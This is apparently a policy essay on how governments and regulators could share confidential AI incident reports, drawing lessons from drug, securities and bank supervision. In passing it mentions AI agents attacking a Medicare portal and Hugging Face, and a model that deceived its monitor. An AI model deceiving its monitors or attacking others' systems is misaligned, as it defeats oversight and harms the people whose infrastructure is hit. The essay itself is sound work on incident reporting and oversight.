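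Secrecy need not slow down a report once a company decides to make one. The European Commission asks developers to send serious incident reports through EU SEND, a system that keeps them confidential on the way to the AI Office. Concern about the EU's own secrets did, however, delay the Commission's access to Anthropic's Mythos model for testing. Swissinfo reports that by July Anthropic had allowed ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to analyse the model, while the Commission was still negotiating its own terms. The Commission wanted tests that would not endanger essential infrastructure or let the company pick up sensitive information.

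### Three plans for warning other governments

Governments responded to the incidents with several plans to notify each other of future ones. The United States and China agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents when their presidents met in September. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed the channel days earlier for incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how it would work, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. The next round of dialogue between the two countries was due in November.

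Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told the newspaper that such a system would not require the two governments to trust each other first. They would need named contacts, agreed categories of incident and emergency procedures, which could help them establish what had happened before either misread the other's intentions. The system would only help if officials answered, and US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, doubted that the two sides would use the new channel effectively, and The Straits Times notes that companies have no part in it.

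Lizzi C. Lee and Simon Hedlin make a more basic objection in a commentary that the Slovenian newspaper Delo carried. They argue that leading American and Chinese companies do not give their governments the information the channel would need, so the governments can't pass it on. No federal law makes American developers report incidents, and the voluntary accord that several of them signed at the White House in September sets no deadlines and does not require them to inform regulators. China's government has more power over its companies but divides it among several agencies, some of which lack the technical skill to judge an advanced model. Many of the people who have that skill work in private institutes that cannot demand access.

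The 2026 incidents support the objection. A US promise to warn Australia about American agents would not have helped the Medicare portal in July, because OpenAI itself had apparently not found the breach. The objection slightly overstates the problem on the American side, since states can send their incident reports to the federal government. But only California's law was in force in 2026, and the state's officials said that even the Hugging Face attack fell below the law's threshold.

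Singapore's plan partly avoids the problem by looking beyond developers. At an online meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission on 28 October, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed a small pilot for reporting AI incidents. Participants would first agree on categories of incident and what information to share, then work out how to collect and exchange that information securely, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*. Wong based the idea on aviation, where people report near misses as well as accidents. He noted that governments and businesses also use AI models and encounter failures that no law requires anyone to report. CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot* adds that participation could be voluntary and that sharing would respect security and commercial sensitivities.

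Reports from users and victims would have helped in one of the two cases. Hugging Face detected its intruders and went public five days before OpenAI did, though it could not say whose agents they were. Services Australia apparently noticed nothing until the email arrived, so it would have had nothing to report to a pilot.

According to Global News, early endorsers of the French-led declaration of November included Japan, Norway, the Netherlands, Bahrain and Canada, along with Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the Canadian developer Cohere. They support early-warning systems for "serious cyber and AI control incidents" and a public repository of risk assessments in a standard format. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor in Ottawa, agreed with the declaration's contents but expected it to achieve little because no regulator would enforce it.

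| | US–China channel | Singapore's pilot | French-led declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | The two governments | None yet; open to interested countries and other parties | Governments including France, Japan and Canada; developers including OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Binding? | No binding terms announced | No | No |
| What they would share | Incidents that could threaten national security | Incidents and near misses, in agreed categories | Warnings of serious incidents; risk assessments |
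| Protection of secrets | Not explained | Secure exchange, still to be designed | Only non-sensitive information in the repository; nothing reported for warnings |

None of the three has worked out rules for confidential material yet. An official in Brussels who wanted to put a developer's incident report into Singapore's pilot would still have to meet Article 78(5)'s conditions for sending confidential information outside the EU.

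Of the three, only the declaration has the support of OpenAI, which knew about the Medicare breach in August. Under a similar promise, OpenAI might have written to the Signals Directorate that month instead of to a public inbox in September. But Global News doesn't mention a deadline for warnings or a list of whom to contact.

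## How drug, securities and bank regulators share confidential files

Those three plans lack written rules on who may receive a company's confidential file, what they may do with it and whose agreement they need. Drug, securities and bank regulators already have such rules and routinely send confidential files abroad, so agencies can share files and still keep them secret. It is less clear how much these exchanges achieve, and whether AI authorities are similar enough to these regulators to copy their approach.

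### Medicines: from redacted to full reports

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects factories that make drugs for the American market. About 58% of them were overseas by September 2023, according to *Drug Safety* (2024), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO. A European regulator may have inspected one of these factories a few months before the FDA is due to. The regulator's report would save the FDA a trip, but it may also describe the company's manufacturing secrets.

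By default, the FDA can tell a foreign official no more than it would tell any member of the public. Section 20.89 of its regulations, which FindLaw reproduces, makes an exception for confidential commercial information. The foreign agency must first state in writing that it has the authority to protect the information. It must also promise not to disclose it unless the company agrees in writing or the FDA confirms that it is no longer confidential. The FDA must then find that one of three grounds applies:

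- the company has authorised the exchange in writing;
- the exchange would serve public health, because the foreign government would know more about a product's safety, efficacy or quality, or about an investigation;
- the recipient is a scientist visiting the FDA, who signs a promise of confidentiality, has no disqualifying financial interest and works with files that stay under the FDA's physical control.

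The company's consent is therefore enough to allow an exchange, but it isn't required. If Health Canada needs a company's safety data, the FDA can send the data on public-health grounds even if the company objects. The company's permission matters later, if Health Canada wants to publish the data. By contrast, an AI security institute that has promised a developer originator consent needs the developer's permission before it shares the data at all.

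The FDA has had this power since a 1993 rule, according to the Federal Register (1998). A later Federal Register notice mentions a similar regulation for US state officials. That regulation could be a model for a federal AI agency that wanted to share reports with California or Illinois, since the Trade Secrets Act allows disclosures authorised by a properly made regulation.

Manufacturing secrets had stronger protection. Apart from the visiting scientists, foreign officials could see them only if the company expressly agreed in writing. The FDA therefore removed trade secrets from the inspection reports it sent to Europe, as the trade publication Pink Sheet explained, even though the two sides had had confidentiality arrangements since 2003.

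In 2012 Congress amended section 708 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, to let the FDA share trade secrets with foreign governments. The FDA commissioner must personally certify that the foreign government has the authority and a "demonstrated ability" to protect trade secrets. The foreign government must promise in writing to keep the information confidential until the company gives written permission or the US health secretary declares a relevant public health emergency.

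Even then, the FDA may share information about a factory inspection only if the foreign government could otherwise obtain it and will use it solely for civil regulatory purposes. If the FDA has reasonable grounds to believe that a drug is reasonably likely to kill or seriously harm people or animals, it may share other trade secrets as part of an investigation or to alert the foreign government that it may need to investigate.

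The European Medicines Agency's *Strengthening EU-US cooperation in medicine inspections* (2017) announced the first commitment that allowed the FDA to send full inspection reports to the EU authorities. The agency and the European Commission's health department signed the commitment, and the FDA publishes the text. Under it, the FDA may supply trade secrets on request, at its own discretion. The two EU bodies promise to tell the FDA promptly if a court or parliament demands those secrets, unless doing so would harm the proceedings.

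The commitment is not legally binding, and the EU bodies cannot promise absolute secrecy because EU law gives the public a right of access to their documents. They promise only to rely in good faith on the exceptions in that law. The FDA accepted this, so an AI authority does not need a perfect guarantee before exchanging files.

The rules on onward sharing are stricter. The EU bodies may pass trade secrets to a member state's authority only if that authority has its own arrangement with the FDA, and they must tell the FDA when they do. The FDA therefore had to sign a commitment with each national regulator in the 28 member states before sharing unredacted reports with it, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

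American law also protects information that foreign regulators send to the FDA. If a foreign regulator voluntarily shares a company's trade secrets as part of a joint effort, the FDA can refuse a public request for them as if the company had submitted them directly. Under Section 708, the FDA can also withhold certain drug information from abroad if a written agreement covers it. That exemption ends on the date set in the agreement, or after 36 months if the agreement sets none. The AI laws of California and Illinois have no similar clause to protect summaries received from New York.

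### What the exchange of inspection reports achieved

The FDA and European regulators needed a separate mutual recognition agreement to rely on the foreign reports they were permitted to read. Under it, they use each other's inspections in place of their own. The EU and the United States had agreed to do this in 1998, but according to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026), they never fully implemented the agreement. They revived it in 2017.

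The second attempt also took years. From 2014, FDA experts travelled to Europe to watch EU officials audit the inspectors of all 28 member states. The FDA also checked each authority's rules on conflicts of interest. It recognised the first group of countries in November 2017 and the last, Slovakia, in July 2019. Veterinary products took until May 2026, and the agreement still does not cover human vaccines.

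By December 2019, the FDA had deferred 157 inspections in the EU after reading its partners' findings, according to *Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex*, an article by the FDA official responsible for global policy (Abdoo, 2019). The EU had carried out 29 inspections at the FDA's request, and the FDA had carried out 14 at the EU's request. The US-EU mutual recognition agreement cut the FDA's routine surveillance inspections in the EU by 25% in 2019, according to an FDA report quoted in the trade article *MRA*.

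Use of the agreement has since fluctuated. GAO found that European regulators' reports on factories in their own countries replaced about 100 FDA inspections in fiscal year 2019 and over 160 in 2020. Partner inspections numbered 44 in 2022, when regulators were still travelling less, and 198 in 2024, according to RAPS. The FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* counts 61 in fiscal year 2025, compared with 1,248 inspections by the FDA itself. The FDA's own foreign inspections rose only from 540 to 546 that year, so it did not clearly make up for the drop in partner reports with more trips. But it also used a record 69 partner inspections to assess factories named in pending drug applications.

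Sharing has saved the FDA a modest part of its inspection work. In 2019 it replaced roughly 100 inspections, while the agency carried out 1,671 itself. These figures do not show whether patients were safer. The FDA asked a committee of the US National Academies to examine such agreements around the world, and the committee found what Abdoo calls a "surprising lack of data" on their successes and difficulties.

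GAO's report describes some of the limits on this cooperation. The FDA still inspects in Europe when a foreign inspection had a different scope, when a confidential informant has raised a concern or when litigation is likely. American law treats sunscreen and anti-cavity toothpaste as drugs, while European regulators treat them as cosmetics, so there may be no suitable European report. The FDA can ask a European regulator to inspect a factory for it, but the regulator does not always do so in time. During a trial of unannounced inspections in India, FDA staff twice arrived at a factory to find another country's regulator already there.

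The FDA finds it harder to use reports from regulators it has no mutual recognition agreement with, because it has to assess each one separately. It once received a three-page report that had too little detail to be useful. An AI authority would have the same problem with a vague internal-use summary from another country.

### Securities: one memorandum for more than a hundred regulators

The FDA's approach requires a separate commitment from each recipient. Securities regulators began similarly, with bilateral agreements, but the network became cumbersome. For every pair of 129 authorities to have an agreement, they would need 8,256 agreements (129 × 128 ÷ 2). In 2002 the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) offered securities regulators one text to sign instead.

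IOSCO's *Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding* (2002) is not legally binding, but a regulator must pass a review before signing it. The applicant completes a questionnaire about its legal powers and attaches the laws that support its answers. A team of experienced regulators checks the answers, a screening group makes a recommendation, and a committee of chairmen decides. If the applicant lacks a required power, IOSCO tells it which one, and it can apply again after its legislature has changed the law.

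The review covers secrecy and blocking laws, so a regulator whose national law forbids it to share bank records cannot join, even if it promises to do its best. The team checks written laws, whereas the FDA sent people to watch inspectors at work, so a regulator with careless staff could pass IOSCO's review if its laws were excellent. IOSCO can later remove a signatory whose willingness or ability to comply has demonstrably changed.

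Suppose the Australian regulator suspects that someone used a broker in Brazil to buy shares just before a takeover. It writes to its Brazilian counterpart, setting out the facts, the purpose of its investigation, the records it wants and the Australian laws that the trader may have broken. The Brazilian regulator must hand over relevant documents from its own files and, if necessary, make the broker produce others. It cannot refuse on the grounds that the trade would have been legal in Brazil.

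It can refuse on four grounds:

- compliance would violate its own country's law;
- its country has already begun criminal proceedings against the same people over the same facts, or has finally punished them on the same charges, unless Australia is seeking a different kind of sanction;
- the request does not follow the memorandum;
- the public interest or an "essential national interest" requires refusal.

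It must give reasons and consult the Australian regulator. The later enhanced version, in IOSCO's *Text of the EMMoU*, requires an authority to consult before refusing and to include a written explanation with the refusal.

The Australian regulator may use the records for the purpose stated in its request and for related ones, including public enforcement proceedings and helping a criminal prosecution. Any unrelated use needs the Brazilian regulator's consent. The memorandum gives private parties, such as the broker and the trader, no right to suppress information or challenge a request. If someone in Australia makes a legally enforceable demand for the records, the Australian regulator must notify the Brazilian regulator before complying and claim any available exemptions.

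IOSCO's terms give a company much less protection than the FDA's do. Section 708 limits information about factory inspections to civil regulatory purposes, while IOSCO's terms allow a regulator to use shared information to assist a criminal prosecution. Regulators investigating insider trading would struggle to work without that permission. But a developer writing a candid report on its monitoring would probably prefer the FDA's limit, and might write more because of it.

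Under paragraph 13, signatories should make "all reasonable efforts" to send each other useful information without waiting for a request. Published AI agreements lack an equivalent duty that names specific findings. In the earlier example of the flawed monitor, such a duty would at least have made UK AISI's staff ask who else could use their test result.

Eight authorities signed the MMoU in its first year, and 86 had signed after ten, according to Mondo Visione's *The IOSCO MMoU*. IOSCO put pressure on the rest to sign. A resolution described in CMS's *IOSCO* (2013) called for gradually restricting non-signatories' influence over IOSCO's key decisions, and regulators must now sign to qualify for full membership. By October 2022, 129 had signed, according to IOSCO (2022). Requests for information rose from 56 in 2003 to 5,532 in 2021.

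Those figures count requests, so they don't show how many authorities refused, how long answers took or how many cases the answers helped to win. Part of the growth comes from the larger membership. Still, regulators probably wouldn't send thousands of requests a year if they rarely got anything useful back.

The enhanced memorandum of 2017, which requires regulators to have more enforcement powers, has gained signatories more slowly. Mondo Visione's *Securities Commission Malaysia Signs IOSCO's Enhanced Multilateral MOU* (2025) reports that three authorities joined the 27 existing signatories in May 2025. IOSCO wants every signatory of the original memorandum to move to the enhanced one eventually, but many would presumably need new laws first.

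### Banks: a standing group for each company

Securities regulators make requests under IOSCO's memorandum when they suspect wrongdoing. Bank supervisors also share information without any such suspicion, through supervisory colleges, each a standing group of the authorities that supervise one international bank. In the EU, the supervisor of the whole banking group chairs the college and decides who attends each meeting. Members exchange assessments of the bank's risks, and the EU authorities use these assessments to decide jointly how much capital the group needs.

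Under Article 53 of the EU's 2013 Capital Requirements Directive, bank supervisors may disclose confidential information to outsiders only in a summary or aggregate form that does not identify a bank, with exceptions such as criminal cases. But it does not stop EU supervisors from exchanging information with each other.

Article 55 lets EU authorities share information with foreign supervisors only for supervisory tasks, and only if the foreign supervisors guarantee professional secrecy at least equivalent to the EU's. If the information came from another member state, that state's authority must expressly agree before it is passed on, but the bank has no veto. A foreign supervisor can take part in a college only if all the EU authorities concerned consider its secrecy rules equivalent. The European Banking Authority published a recommendation in 2015 on which foreign authorities met the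 standard, so that each college would not have to repeat the analysis.

"Equivalent" sounds stricter than the "adequate" confidentiality that Article 78(5) of the AI Act requires, but it is easier to apply because an assessor can compare the foreign law with Article 53 line by line. The European Commission could similarly publish assessments of the foreign authorities most likely to ask for AI files, so that an official in Brussels would know in advance whether New York's confidentiality rules were adequate.

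Supervisors who share information may still disagree about what it means. Fortis, a Belgian-Dutch banking and insurance group, came close to collapse in September 2008. Its Belgian and Dutch supervisors had long shared information. But a working group of the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, reported in 2010 that the supervisors had interpreted that information differently and disagreed about how urgent the crisis was. The governments ended up dividing Fortis largely along national lines. The EU has since added procedures for settling disagreements between supervisors.

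### How much of this would work for AI

The clearing house that Adan and colleagues propose borrows from finance. The table compares the arrangements for medicines, securities and banks with the situation for frontier AI in late 2026.

| Feature | Medicines (FDA and EU) | Securities (IOSCO) | Banks (EU colleges) | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory powers | Yes | Yes, and signatories use them for each other | Yes | Partly in the EU and the three US states; none at the security institutes |
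| Who checks the recipient's secrecy | FDA commissioner | IOSCO's reviewers | The EU supervisors | Each authority, if anyone |
| Limit on use | Civil regulatory purposes, for trade secrets from inspections | Purpose of the request, including prosecution | Supervisory tasks | Varies by law and contract |
| Can the company veto an exchange? | No, if the FDA can rely on a legal ground other than consent | No | No | Often, at the institutes |
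| Main document | Inspection report | Records for a particular case | Risk assessment of a banking group | No settled form |

The lack of compulsory powers is a serious difference, but it applies mainly to the institutes. New York can compel reports, and they go to a financial regulator whose staff already work with confidential bank files. An exchange between New York and the AI Office would be more like these older systems than one between UK AISI and its American counterpart would be.

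The older systems also depend on authorities having similar jobs. Section 20.89 covers foreign officials who "perform counterpart functions", and the test in section 708 is whether the recipient could have obtained the inspection information itself. That test would probably let New York send the AI Office a report about a model on sale in Europe, because the AI Office can demand documents about that model directly. If a company used a model only in San Francisco and the AI Act did not cover it, the AI Office might fail the test. A rule copied from section 708 could therefore block reports about the internal models that foreign authorities know least about.

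Section 708 avoids part of this problem because its separate rule for dangerous drugs does not require the recipient to have its own power to obtain the information. A similar rule for AI could let an authority warn another country that agents running on a developer's internal model had attacked computers there, even if the recipient had no authority over the developer. The rule would need a definition of danger that an official could apply quickly, and "reasonably likely to kill or seriously harm" is harder to judge for a model that has deceived its monitor than for a contaminated drug.

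Differences in document types may be the easiest to reduce. Drug inspectors know what a factory report should contain because their governments have spent decades developing manufacturing standards. AI authorities have no comparable standard for an internal-use summary, but they would not need decades to adopt a common format, such as the one Delaney and colleagues propose. The FDA and its European partners also show that authorities can read each other's reports before they are ready to rely on them. California could likewise learn from the EU's file on a model without accepting the EU's judgement of it.

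National security is a harder problem. Under IOSCO's memorandum, a country can refuse a request on grounds of essential national interest, and the system works as long as refusals are rare. A government that considers every frontier model a strategic asset could refuse every time and still comply with such a clause. The drug commitment lists "designated national security information" among the material that the FDA might send. Such information seldom appears in a description of a tablet factory, but it might make up nearly all of a report on an internal model's hacking skills.

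Frontier developers are concentrated in the United States and China, which also weakens reciprocity. The FDA and European regulators want each other's reports partly because many factories in each place supply the other. US authorities hold most of the files on internal models and would receive few in return. Other countries can offer UK AISI's test results, for example, or the AI Office's power to inspect models on the European market. IOSCO's members could also make membership conditional on cooperation, because many regulators wanted to influence the forum. The network of AI security institutes might not have the same leverage over the United States.

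Because there are so few developers, aggregate figures of the kind bank supervisors publish would do little to hide individual companies' information, but a college for each developer would be practical. For a company like the one in the earlier example, the members might be California, New York, Illinois and the AI Office, with the two institutes invited to give technical advice. They could meet every quarter, after the company had filed its summaries, to review its internal models and the systems that monitor them. The main weakness of a system based on requests is that officials have to suspect a problem before they compare information, and regular meetings would avoid this.

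Such a college would still need legal work before its first meeting. California and Illinois would have to authorise their agencies to share internal-use summaries, and the AI Office would need a confidentiality arrangement covering the state authorities. The institutes might have to join as expert advisers bound by secrecy, since they do not supervise anyone, and the developer would have to release them from any promise to get its consent before sharing. A college of only the three states would need far fewer changes, and New York could start by sharing its own summaries with the other two in 2027.
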